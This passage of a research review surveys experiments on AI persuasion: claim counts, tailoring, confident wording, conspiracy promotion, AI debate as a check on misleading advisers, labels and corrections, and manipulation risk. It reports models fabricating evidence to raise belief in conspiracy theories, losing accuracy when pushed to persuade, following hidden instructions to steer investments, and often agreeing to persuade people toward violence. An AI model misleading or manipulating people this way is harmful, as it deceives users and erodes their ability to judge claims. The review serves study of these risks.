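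It remains unclear why more claims persuade. Each claim might strengthen the case a little. A longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular judge. Judges might also take the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing each claim. The researchers' data can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Models that did worse with more facts

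Chen and colleagues used exactly the same information prompt in their American experiments and found no overall benefit, although it should help most models if information drives persuasion. The table below shows how many people in every 100 took the chatbot's side because of the conversation.

| Model | Basic prompt | Information prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.5 | 19.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.4 | 18.2 |
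| GPT-4.1 | 17.1 | 12.7 |
| Grok 4 (August) | 14.8 | 15.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Grok 4 (November) | 10.4 | 13.7 |

The evidence for the losses in OpenAI's models is stronger than the evidence for the gains in Claude and Grok. GPT-4.1's effect fell by 4.4 people per 100, while the August gains for Claude and Grok were less than one person per 100 and could easily be due to chance. GPT-5 had been the most persuasive model in the November experiment with the basic prompt, but its effect fell by nearly half.

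Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate 4,790 conversations from 1 to 5 on each of ten persuasive strategies. Using sources, evidence and numbers had almost no association with opinion change. Suggesting an action, such as calling a state representative, had the strongest association. Each extra point on that strategy was associated with 0.38 points more opinion change on a five-point scale. GPT-5 suggested actions unusually often with the basic prompt, which may be why it was so persuasive.

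That analysis is exploratory, and cause and effect could run the other way. A model might suggest calling a representative because the person has already started to agree. A rating from 1 to 5 is also a crude measure of information. Conversations with 12 and 37 claims could both get a high score, so the rating may miss differences that a count would show.

The randomised comparison of prompts is harder to dismiss. Chen and colleagues suggest that the effect of the prompt depends on the model, and most of the models they tested were newer than those in the *Levers* study. The choice of issues may also matter. Americans have argued about immigration and the minimum wage for years, so participants may have learned less from extra facts than they would have on some of the 707 British issues. But the choice of issues can't explain why the same prompt affected models so differently on the same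 two issues.

Telling a model to concentrate on evidence can add facts, but the model may also stop making moral arguments or suggesting what to do next. Chen and colleagues found that moral appeals did become less prominent. If those appeals had been persuasive, the extra facts might not make up for losing them.

Every AI persuader in the contest with debaters had the information prompt. If GPT-5.4 responds to that prompt as GPT-5 did, the prompt may have made it less persuasive, and AI's lead over people could be larger with a different prompt.

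### Opinions and actions

Facts may change people's opinions without leading them to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues tested this in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), using real petitions on subjects such as nuclear weapons, the treatment of pigs and facial recognition. They recruited 14,779 British adults for two experiments. To sign, participants had to enter their name and email address on a separate website and agree to receive messages from the organisation behind the petition.

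The conversations lasted about seven minutes on average. In the first experiment, they raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points compared with a chat on a neutral topic. In the second, which used newer models and different prompts, they raised it by 19.7 points.

But the information prompt was no better than the others at getting people to sign petitions. In the first experiment, it raised support for the petitions by 0.20 standard deviations (the typical spread of people's answers), compared with 0.07 for other prompts. The share of people who signed rose by about 12 percentage points with the information prompt and 13 with the others.

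The second experiment compared eight strategies. Giving facts about the issue was among the best for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures, which it raised by 16.2 points. Helping people make a concrete plan for when and how to act raised signatures by 21.2 points. A prompt that let the model combine all the strategies did best, at 23.7 points.

The amount judges said they had learned followed the same pattern. In the first experiment, people changed their opinions more in the conditions where they reported learning more, with a correlation of .87. The correlation between reported learning and signing was −.15, which is indistinguishable from zero.

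The researchers also found no correlation between a condition's effect on opinions and its effect on signing (.05 in the first experiment and .18 in the second). This is limited evidence that the two effects are unrelated, because the figures come from only 15 and eight conditions, respectively. By a standard calculation, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −.5 to .5 in the first experiment and −.6 to .8 in the second. The eight strategies also had fairly similar effects on signing, which makes a correlation harder to detect.

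The direct comparison of prompts is better evidence, and in the second experiment the researchers had preregistered it. The information prompt did less well there than prompts aimed at getting people to act, but it still persuaded about 16 more people in every 100 to sign.

One likely reason is that opinions and signing rates changed among different people. In an exploratory analysis, opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while signing rose mostly among those who had. More facts would do little to change the opinion of someone who already objects to how farmers keep pigs, but that person may never have been asked to sign anything.

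Some information may still help people to act. When Claude Opus 4.6 out-raised professional canvassers for Save the Children, it was instructed to explain what an individual donation achieves. Such facts give people who already care about a cause a reason to think their own contribution matters. Claim density does not distinguish these facts from facts about the size of the problem.

### Tailoring arguments to the person

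If a long list of claims persuades because it is likely to include the right argument for each judge, a persuader who knew the judge well should need fewer claims. Personal data might provide that knowledge, which is why many people worry about microtargeting, or tailoring political messages to individuals.

The best-known evidence for tailoring is *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi et al., 2025), in which 900 people debated online against another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received personal details about the participant, such as age, gender, education and political affiliation.

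GPT-4 with these details was more persuasive than human opponents without them in 64.4 per cent of the comparisons that were not tied. Those are odds of about 1.81 to 1, which the researchers report as an 81.2 per cent increase in the odds of higher agreement. The confidence interval for that increase runs from 26.0 to 160.7 per cent, which corresponds to GPT-4 being more persuasive in about 56 to 72 per cent of those comparisons. Without the details, GPT-4's advantage over people was not statistically significant.

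The *Levers* study found a much smaller benefit. Hackenburg and colleagues put the judge's opinion and the judge's own explanation of it into the prompt, trained models on conversations that included personal data, and gave the data to the reward model that chose between possible replies. The last two methods also used details such as age, education, party and trust in AI. On average, tailoring added 0.43 points (confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), less than a fifth of the gain from the information prompt. No method added more than one point.

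An earlier experiment with single messages had a similar result. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024), GPT-4 wrote political messages using readers' demographic and political details. These messages were not significantly more persuasive than messages written without those details.

The studies disagree partly because they compared different things. Salvi and colleagues' main result compares GPT-4 with personal data to people without it, so it includes any advantage that GPT-4 had without the data. The *Levers* result compares models that had personal data with models that didn't. GPT-4's lead in the Salvi study was significant with the data and not without it, but that doesn't show that tailoring worked. Two similar leads can easily fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold, especially when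 900 people are spread over 12 conditions.

The *Levers* conversations were also less structured. Participants could say what they liked for up to ten turns, whereas Salvi and colleagues used a debate with separate stages for opening arguments, rebuttals and conclusions. A model without personal data could learn what mattered to a judge during the open conversation, which would make having the data beforehand less useful. The small benefit of supplying data in advance therefore doesn't rule out that models adapt to what judges tell them.

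Demographic details may be a poor guide to which argument will persuade someone. Two retired teachers who vote for the same party can oppose a housing policy for opposite reasons. But this can't fully explain the *Levers* result, because judges had also described their views in their own words. The models may have used those descriptions poorly, much as OpenAI's o3 did poorly in MindGames when it had to find out a player's preferences.

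The evidence suggests that the kinds of tailoring researchers have tested have a small average benefit. It is less informative about a chatbot that has talked with someone every day for a year and might know about a recent bereavement or an unpaid debt. None of these studies gave a model such personal information.

### Confident wording

People often treat confidence as a sign of knowledge. When a stranger says that the answer is definitely Canberra, a listener can reasonably suspect that the stranger knows. A model that writes with the same certainty about everything could gain trust without giving better reasons.

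Liu and colleagues looked for an effect of confident wording in their quiz, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet had out-persuaded paid people with both honest and false advice. They counted maximisers, which are words such as "absolutely", "completely" and "definitely". They also used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the difference between two persuaders is statistically linked to a feature of their writing. Claude used maximisers at a higher rate than people did, and this accounted for part of its advantage.

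Other features of the writing explained less of Claude's advantage. Claude's messages were longer than the human ones and needed roughly an eighth-grade reading level, while the human messages needed less than a fourth-grade level. Message length seemed to matter when the researchers tested it alone, but its effect was no longer significant when they tested several features together. Claude also used fewer hedges, such as "maybe", but neither this nor the emotional content of the messages explained its advantage.

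The analysis was exploratory, and nobody randomly assigned how confident the messages sounded. Claude may have used more maximisers in messages that also had more detailed or better arguments. A mediation analysis can't separate their effects unless it also measures the quality of the argument.

The experiments with debaters are evidence against this explanation. Hackenburg and colleagues counted the same kinds of words and found that the newer AI models used fewer maximisers, fewer boosters (milder intensifiers such as "very") and fewer hedges than the skilled human persuaders. Adjusting for all three did not reduce AI's lead.

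Both results could be correct in their own settings. The quiz had right answers that Claude might know and the quiz taker might not, so Claude's certainty was a useful clue. On a question of government policy, a confident tone shows only that the speaker has a strong opinion. The models also differed, and the instruction to provide facts may have led the newer ones to write more like a briefing than a sales pitch.

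Hedging may still make a model less persuasive. In the conversations that Chen and colleagues analysed, each extra point on the rating for hedging and trade-offs was associated with 0.12 points less movement on the opinion scale. But that rating combines uncertain wording with admitting that a policy has drawbacks, and the drawbacks themselves give people a reason not to change their minds. An experiment could test the effect of wording alone by giving judges the same arguments and changing only words such as "definitely" and "perhaps".

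## Whether people can tell accurate arguments from inaccurate ones

If a model persuades mainly by making many factual claims, it matters a lot whether people notice when the claims are false. The truth might have an advantage because a true conclusion usually has more good evidence behind it, and a false claim may conflict with something the listener already knows. But a persuader who is free to invent evidence can supply whatever claim would be most convincing. In experiments where one model talks with one person, the truth has had little or no advantage on average. People seem to do better when a second model argues the other side, though there is less evidence for this.

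### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo summarised the theory, and participants rated from 0 to 100 how sure they were that it was true. Some then had three rounds of conversation with the model, about eight minutes in all, in which it tried to rebut their evidence. The others chatted with it about a neutral topic.

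Belief in the theory fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first study and by 12.3 points more in the second. In the first study, 27 per cent of the people who discussed their theory ended up below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2 per cent of the control group. Belief fell by about 6 points even among people who considered the theory extremely important to their worldview. Two months later, belief was no higher than straight after the conversation, whereas nearly half of the effect on political opinions in Chen and colleagues' research had disappeared within five weeks.

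These figures predate September 2026, when Costello, Pennycook and Rand corrected the study's public data. The correction lowered the number of believers in the main analyses from 2,190 to 2,044, but the corrected summary still gives a reduction in belief of about 20 per cent that lasted two months.

According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2 per cent of the model's claims as true, 0.8 per cent as misleading and none as false. The experiment is therefore good evidence that accurate arguments can change stubborn beliefs, but it can't show that the arguments worked because they were accurate, since the model never argued for a conspiracy theory.

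### Talking people into them

The same three researchers and several new colleagues later ran four studies with 3,996 Americans, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026). Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it between 25 and 75. The researchers then randomly assigned the model to argue for or against the theory. A fact-check classified 91 per cent of the theories as false and 2 per cent as true, so arguing for a theory nearly always meant arguing for something false.

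The first three studies used GPT-4o. In two of them, the instructions allowed the model to invent evidence, whichever side it argued. In the third, it had to use only accurate and truthful arguments.

| Version of GPT-4o | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Fall in belief when it argued against | False claims when arguing for | False claims when arguing against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
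| Safeguards removed, free to invent | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard, free to invent | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Standard, told to be accurate | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

When the model was free to invent evidence, it was about as persuasive arguing for the conspiracy theories as against them. OpenAI's safeguards made no noticeable difference, as the standard model tried to promote the theory in 97 per cent of cases. After the standard model gave one participant fabricated evidence, their confidence that the government spreads chemical trails from aircraft to control people's behaviour rose from 49 to 99 per cent.

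When the model promoted a theory, participants also rated its arguments as somewhat stronger and said it gave them more new information. This could be because they had chosen theories they found partly believable, so its arguments supported what they already suspected.

Costello and colleagues found one possible advantage for the truth. In the first study, 16 per cent of people moved by 40 points or more when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7 per cent when it argued for it. Part of this difference may come from the scale, because the average participant started at 55, slightly nearer the top. Someone who starts at 65, for example, can fall by 40 points but cannot rise that far.

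These studies had no control group that discussed a neutral topic, but comparing the two directions doesn't require one. A more important limit is that every participant was undecided at the start, so the results don't show that a model could convert someone who firmly rejects a theory. The 2024 experiment, by contrast, did change the minds of firm believers.

### What changed when the model had to be accurate

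In the third study, instructing the model to be accurate cut its success in promoting conspiracy theories by nearly two-thirds but had little effect on its success in arguing against them. The researchers did not preregister this study separately and describe its results as exploratory.

The instruction worked in two ways. In about 15 per cent of the conversations where the model was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't, often because it began to present accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. In the rest, the model argued for the theory but was less persuasive than without the instruction.

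The reported averages allow a rough estimate of how much each contributed. If *x* is the average rise in the 85.2 per cent of conversations where the model followed its instructions, then

0.852*x* − 0.148 × 14.4 = 4.55

This gives an *x* of about 7.8 points. The fall from 11.9 to 7.8 reflects weaker arguments, and the further fall to 4.55 reflects the conversations in which the model didn't promote the theory. By this estimate, weaker arguments account for slightly more than half of the reduction, whereas Costello and colleagues attribute it largely to those conversations. The split is approximate, because the model may have changed sides on the theories with the least evidence in their favour.

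A rise of nearly 8 points from mostly accurate arguments is still substantial. Across the first three studies, promoting a theory worked even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims. The model could select suggestive facts, leave out context, or put two true statements side by side to imply a false conclusion. Psychologists call this paltering. A fact-checker who examines each statement separately won't catch it, just as nobody would catch the missing fifth figure in the congestion-charge example.

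The fourth study tested newer models, again with permission to invent evidence. Three of them promoted conspiracy theories very effectively.

| Model | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Fall in belief when it argued against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 41% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 89% |

Claude made false claims at about half the rate of the other two models and was at least as persuasive. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but this also suggests that a model can mislead people without making many false claims.

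The fourth model, GPT-5.2, tried to promote the theory in only 21 per cent of cases. In most of the rest it argued against the theory, and belief fell by an average of 14 points. So a developer can build a capable model that resists this instruction, though the other three companies' models did not.

### Beliefs that people would share

The fourth study also asked participants to write a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and to say how likely they were to share it. On this measure, the truth had a clear advantage. After the models argued against a theory, the share of people who would publicly post in its favour fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2 points. When Claude and Grok argued for a theory, the share who would post in its favour rose by less than 9 points with each model, and neither increase was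 quite statistically significant.

Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they say in public, since sharing something false can damage their reputation. If so, some participants still had enough doubt about a belief the model had strengthened to keep quiet about it. However, the posts were imaginary because the researchers did not want to spread conspiracy theories online. People may be less careful in a real argument than when answering a survey about what they would do.

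### Accuracy when models are pushed to persuade

In the conspiracy studies, the researchers gave the model permission to lie, but the *Levers* study shows that accuracy can fall without it. Hackenburg and colleagues used a model with web search to check 466,769 claims from their British conversations. It rated 81 per cent as accurate, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of .84).

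The methods that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. Telling the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence reduced the share of accurate claims from 78 to 62 per cent. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70 to 56 per cent in one study and from 82 to 72 per cent in another. Choosing the replies that a reward model predicted would be most persuasive reduced the accuracy of open-weight models by about 2 percentage points. Training those models on earlier persuasive conversations made them about 5 percentage points more accurate but no more persuasive.

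In the conditions that the researchers predicted would be most persuasive, 30 per cent of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent on average. The models also made about four times as many claims in those conditions, so a judge would have read nearly seven inaccurate claims in a typical conversation instead of about one.

The false claims do not seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B to use fabricated information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but its persuasiveness did not change significantly. Across all conditions, more inaccurate claims were not associated with more persuasion after the researchers adjusted for the total number of claims. The inaccuracies may occur because a model that tries to produce 25 facts in a few minutes runs out of accurate ones.

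The test with fabricated information was weak because inaccuracy rose by only 2.5 points, so it gives little idea of what would happen if a model doubled its share of false claims. But if inaccurate claims persuade about as well as accurate ones, as these results suggest, a campaign that cares only about winning has no reason to remove them.

### Less accurate arguments for right-leaning candidates

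In all three countries where Lin and colleagues ran election experiments, chatbots that supported right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those that supported left-leaning ones. Vargiu and Nai note that this happened even though the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. David Rand told Scientific American that the pro-Trump model in particular made "way more inaccurate claims".

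Rand's explanation, in an Agence France-Presse report carried by Vanguard, is that models reproduce patterns in their training data, and that many studies have found right-leaning online content to be less accurate. The experiments did not test this explanation. If he is right, a campaign could unintentionally spread more false claims than an opponent using the same chatbot.

In the United States, the less accurate pro-Trump chatbot moved Trump's opponents less than the pro-Harris chatbot moved Harris's opponents. This comparison can't isolate the effect of accuracy, because the two chatbots talked to different voters about different candidates.

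### What a correlation of 0.05 means

These comparisons don't show whether people noticed the false claims as they read them. Hackenburg and colleagues examined this in the experiments with debaters by asking judges, after each conversation, how far they felt their partner had "lied or made things up". These ratings had a correlation of 0.05 with the share of the persuader's claims that a fact-checking system had found to be inaccurate.

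A correlation of 1 would mean that judges' suspicion rose in exact proportion to the share of false claims, and 0 would mean no such relationship. Squaring the correlation gives the proportion of variation the two measures share, which here is 0.25%.

Suppose one persuader gets 10 per cent of claims wrong and another gets 40 per cent wrong. Suppose also that persuaders' shares of false claims have a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points, and judges' suspicion ratings have one of about 25 points on a 100-point scale. The two persuaders are then two standard deviations apart. If the correlation between false claims and suspicion is 0.05, the expected difference in suspicion is 2 × 0.05 × 25, or 2.5 points. A judge's suspicion would therefore be almost no help in identifying the less reliable persuader.

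Imprecise measurement could have hidden a stronger relationship. The usual correction is to divide the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities, where 1 means no random error. Even if both reliabilities were only 0.5, this would raise the correlation from 0.05 to 0.1, which is still very weak.

The question also asked about lying, and a judge who noticed a wrong figure may have thought it was an honest mistake. But other results from the same experiments suggest that judges mostly didn't notice inaccuracies. Inaccurate claims were linked as strongly as accurate ones to judges' feeling that they had learned a lot, and about as strongly to persuasion. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did.

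The judges had little opportunity to check the AI persuader's claims. It made about 37 in a typical 14-minute conversation, and no one had asked the judges to look for errors. People can judge accuracy better when they know something about the subject. In the quiz by Liu and colleagues, people followed honest advice much more often than false advice, and became warier as they caught the model arguing for wrong answers.

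### Debate and consultancy on one question

A listener who can't check a claim may still benefit from hearing an opponent who can. This is the idea behind AI debate. A question based on one in Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, shows how it works. The judge has to decide what American policy on supersonic aircraft did in the 1970s:

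- A: it restricted an existing market.
- B: it concentrated on exploratory research.

The right answer is A. Someone who believes that supersonic airliners never existed will probably choose B.

In consultancy, one model argues for one of the answers, and the judge can ask it questions. Suppose the researchers assign it answer B. It could point out that Congress stopped funding an American supersonic airliner in 1971, before one had flown. This is true, but it suggests that supersonic airliners never got past the research stage. The judge would have to ask whether another country had built one to see the problem, and someone who thinks none ever existed is unlikely to think of that question.

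In debate, a second model argues for A. It can bring up Concorde, the British and French airliner that carried paying passengers from 1976. The judge only needs to notice that the model arguing for B has no good answer to this, and doesn't need to have heard of Concorde before. Supporters of debate hope that exposing a false argument will generally be easier than maintaining one.

This hope depends on which false claims the losing side can make without being caught. The model arguing for B could claim that Concorde made only test flights. The judge would then see two models confidently contradict each other about a fact, and would have no way to tell which was right.

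### Verified quotations

In the best-known early experiments, debaters argued about questions on a story that the judges could not read. The debaters could quote from the story, and judges could see which quotations were genuine, which gave them a partial way to check the arguments. Julian Michael and colleagues used this setup in 2023, and Akbir Khan and colleagues used it in 2024 with language models as debaters.

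In both experiments, judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many of the judges' errors with human consultants in the 2023 experiment arose because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. Khan and colleagues also found that judges became more accurate when debaters were selected for persuasiveness, but less accurate when consultants were more persuasive. *Confirmation bias* (2025) attributes the lower accuracy to judges agreeing more often with stronger consultants.

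Verified quotations may explain much of this success. A debater defending a wrong answer can't invent a passage, and the story usually contains more passages that support the right answer. The dishonest debater can still quote selectively, but the opponent can then quote the next sentence. More skilful debaters would find better passages, which helps the judge only if those passages tend to favour the truth.

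Other experiments are consistent with this explanation. Carro and colleagues report that short debates in which participants lacked full access to the text did not improve judges' accuracy. They also cite a 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues in which debaters had no text hidden from the judge. In that study, debate did not consistently work better than asking the judge for an answer without one. But these experiments also differed in length, models and judges. A direct test would run the same debates with and without the marks that show which quotations are genuine.

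### Debates about COVID-19

Outside a reading test, judges already have opinions about the subject. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge whether claims were true. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block fewer viral aerosols than surgical masks. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, and the researchers gave it scientific sources to cite.

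Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent, with gains of about 7 points both for people with mainstream views and for sceptics. Consultancy left overall accuracy almost unchanged, at 61.4 per cent before and 60.0 per cent after, but it lowered the accuracy of people with mainstream views by about 7 points and raised that of sceptics by 5.

The small overall change under consultancy is the net result of two large changes. The next table combines the sessions in which the consultant agreed with the judge's first answer and those in which it disagreed.

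| The consultant argued for | Sessions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 218 | 62% | 84% |
| The wrong answer | 230 | 61% | 37% |

Consultants arguing for the wrong answer lowered judges' accuracy about as much as those arguing for the right answer raised it. Arguments for the right answer may have been somewhat more persuasive, because judges who started with the wrong answer switched 75 per cent of the time when the consultant argued for the right one, while judges who started with the right answer switched 51 per cent of the time when the consultant argued for the wrong one. But judges who started with the right answer may also have known more about the subject, which would make them harder to persuade.

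Debate also made judges' confidence more realistic. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's stated confidence and what turned out to be true, so lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, in which they heard only one consultant. The consultancy score is worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always saying "50 per cent".

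The main objection is that consultancy is too easy to beat. Researchers make the consultant argue for the wrong answer half of the time, while an ordinary chatbot usually tries to give the right one. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) makes this criticism of earlier comparisons. Rahman and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of how much it matters. If the consultant argues for the right answer in a share *c* of cases, judges' expected accuracy is

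84*c* + 37(1 − *c*)

This reaches debate's 70 per cent when *c* is about 0.7. If judges reacted in the same way, a single adviser that was right more than 70 per cent of the time would inform them better than a debate would. Debate is more useful when nobody knows how often the adviser is right, or when the adviser has a reason to mislead.

### Debates about unfamiliar science

Carro and colleagues removed the shared sources. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions, including the supersonic aircraft question, on ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about. Each debater made three arguments of up to 100 words. Judges answered the question before and after reading the debate.

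With debate, judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent (from 38 to 53 of 92 judges), a statistically significant improvement. With a consultant, it fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent. This suggests debate can help even when the judge has no verified quotations to rely on.

The debate group's improvement is less impressive because the group started so low. With two possible answers, its accuracy would be expected to return to about 50 per cent if judges simply guessed again. By a standard calculation, the group's true accuracy after debate could be anywhere from about 47 to 67 per cent, so this result alone doesn't establish that judges did better than guessing. A second group of judges read debates and then discussed them with each other. Their accuracy rose from 52 to 63 per cent before the discussion began. This gain was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for the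 number of tests they had run, but an unusually low start can't explain it.

After reading a debate, judges also had some idea of how reliable their answers were. Across the two groups, 61 per cent of answers were right, compared with 74 per cent among judges who were at least 75 per cent confident. When the researchers combined several judges' answers and gave more weight to confident ones, accuracy rose from 46 per cent before the debates to 65 per cent after them. Discussion among the judges did not raise accuracy further.

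To test whether a debate changed people's wider understanding, the researchers asked another group a related question afterwards. For example, someone who had read the debate about American policy might have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. These judges were right 58 per cent of the time, which was not significantly better than chance.

### Labels, warnings and corrections

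Labelling text as AI-written is much simpler than debate, which requires a second model and a patient reader, but labels seem to do little to reduce persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues cite an experiment in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not reduce their effect. Chen and colleagues got the same result with a chatbot that introduced itself as either an AI or a human.

Costello and colleagues noted in 2024 that earlier research had typically found people less receptive to corrections, advice and persuasion labelled as coming from AI. They told their own participants about the AI, and beliefs still changed considerably. These findings may differ partly because researchers measured different things. In the vaccine experiment that Jones and Bergen describe, the label lowered people's ratings of a message, but a label that does this may not reduce the message's effect on their opinions.

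A label also doesn't tell the reader which claims are false. If people responded by trusting every labeled claim less, they would become harder to mislead and, by the same amount, harder to correct.

A more specific warning might work better, but the 2026 conspiracy studies give little reason to expect it. All participants first read that information in the study might not be accurate, yet the model still raised their belief by 12 to 14 points when it was allowed to invent evidence. Because everyone got this warning, the studies can't show whether it reduced the effect.

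In the 2026 studies, frequent AI users changed their views less than other people, and people who trusted AI changed theirs more, whichever side the model took. Experience with chatbots may therefore offer some protection, but the researchers didn't assign anyone to use AI more often, so the studies don't show that practice would make a person harder to mislead. Resisting the model whichever side it takes is also different from being able to tell true claims from false ones.

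Correcting people afterwards had a much clearer effect. After the model had promoted a theory, Costello and colleagues told participants that it might have used false information and had GPT-4o rebut the false claims in a second conversation. In the first study, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. The participant who had become 99 per cent sure about chemical trails ended at 10 per cent.

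People might have become suspicious of everything the first model said, including anything true. The fourth study provides some evidence against this. Participants also had a corrective conversation after a model had argued against a theory, and the earlier fall in belief persisted afterwards. But the correction came immediately, and the correcting model had the full transcript and the first model's instructions. Someone misled by a chatbot at home would have to suspect that something was wrong before looking for a correction.

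## What the results imply for the risk of manipulation

A model that can persuade people, even with claims they don't recognise as false, doesn't harm anyone until somebody uses it to do harm. The results therefore matter more for some kinds of manipulation than for others.

### From capability to harm

A persuasive model causes harm only if five conditions hold. The model must be able to change minds. It must tend to mislead or pressure people, or its user must be willing to make it do so. It must have access to its targets and enough of their attention to make its case. Its effect on them must last until it matters. Finally, that effect must do damage, such as costing someone their savings.

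Akbulut and colleagues argue that manipulation does some harm even when it fails, because the manipulator has tried to bypass the person's ability to reason. They call this process harm, and distinguish it from outcome harm, which occurs when the person's beliefs or behaviour change in a way that is against their interests.

A model can do a lot of damage without being more persuasive than people, because it can hold far more conversations. Suppose a fraudster holds 200 conversations a month and tricks 5 in every 100 people into sending £1,000. The fraudster takes £10,000 from 10 victims. An AI that tricks only 2 in every 100 but holds 20,000 conversations a month takes £400,000 from 400 victims. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly point out that scams and disinformation have so far needed human workers, who are in limited supply.

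### Campaigns and fraudsters

There is strong evidence that language models can persuade people in ways useful to political campaigns. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 48 per cent of judges who initially opposed a policy proposal supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for human persuaders, depending on the group. Refusals are rarely an obstacle, since models will usually argue for or against a minimum wage, and few people would call that misuse. The researchers also cite reports that campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI to hold two-way conversations.

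Getting people to engage is the hardest step for a campaign, because few reply to its texts. Most of the persuasive effect also fades within months. Harm is difficult to establish too, because an accurate argument that changes someone's vote does not obviously harm that person. Whether the campaign does harm depends largely on whether it lies or hides who is speaking.

Fraud can succeed even if a model's influence is brief, and it does obvious damage, but the evidence that models can commit it is weaker. None of these experiments tested whether a model could defraud people, and a realistic test would be unethical. The closest is an investment task that Akbulut and colleagues ran with Gemini 3 Pro. Participants believed they were testing an AI investment platform. They divided an imaginary $1,000, or a similar sum in pounds or rupees, between a steady fund and a riskier one, then talked with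 a model that had hidden instructions to favour one of the funds. Afterwards they could keep a small bonus or invest it using the split they had chosen.

People who had talked with the model were more likely to invest the bonus than people who had read one-sided information cards. This shows that a model can get strangers to invest a little money on its advice. But the researchers had presented the platform as genuine, and a fraudster would have to convince people of that without the researchers' help.

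A fraudster also needs a model that cooperates. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and Godbout, 2025) tested whether models would try to persuade people of harmful things. One model played the persuader and another the listener, while an automated evaluator checked whether the persuader had tried. Leading models refuse almost every direct request for help with a serious crime, but many of them would try to persuade someone else to commit one.

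Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, repeated the test with models released in late 2025. On clearly harmful topics such as violence and human trafficking, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 tried to persuade less than 10 per cent of the time. Gemini 3 Pro did so about 90 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the researchers set Gemini 3 Pro to reason for longer, its rate fell to about 25 per cent.

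Companies can train a model to refuse requests for help manipulating people, though a newer model may refuse less reliably than its predecessor. Refusals are less useful against a fraudster who hides the purpose of a message. For example, a polite note about a delayed parcel looks harmless if the request doesn't reveal where the link leads.

### Firms that decide what models will argue

A company with a popular chatbot already has the access to voters that campaigns lack. Hundreds of millions of people talk with general-purpose chatbots every week, and some of them ask about politics. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that such a company could tilt a political contest even if both sides had equal access to its model, because it decides which positions the model will argue for. If the best model refused to defend a campaign's position, the campaign would have to use a weaker model or human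 persuaders.

Companies can control which positions their models will argue for. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote conspiracy theories, while three rival models agreed to. Few people would object to that refusal, but a company could use the same training to stop its model from arguing for higher taxes on AI companies.

Chatbots can also shift opinions without being told to persuade. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) recruited 4,088 Americans to talk with one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. About 44 per cent of those who discussed a policy topic said the conversation had changed their views. Participants found some models much more accurate and enjoyable than others, but the models did not differ significantly in their effects on opinion.

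This is mildly reassuring about any single company, since a strong slant in one model would probably have shown up as a difference between models. The comparison would not reveal a slant that all six models shared. Hewitt and colleagues cite research that found similar political biases across models, so switching to another chatbot may not help a user avoid them.

The evidence suggests that companies have the capability and access to influence people through their chatbots, with some immediate effect. It doesn't show that companies are willing to do so, because none of these studies looked for companies that use their chatbots to advance their own interests. Governments may also try to influence what models argue. In July 2025 the White House issued an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which covers the models that federal agencies buy.

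### Models that sway the people who assess them

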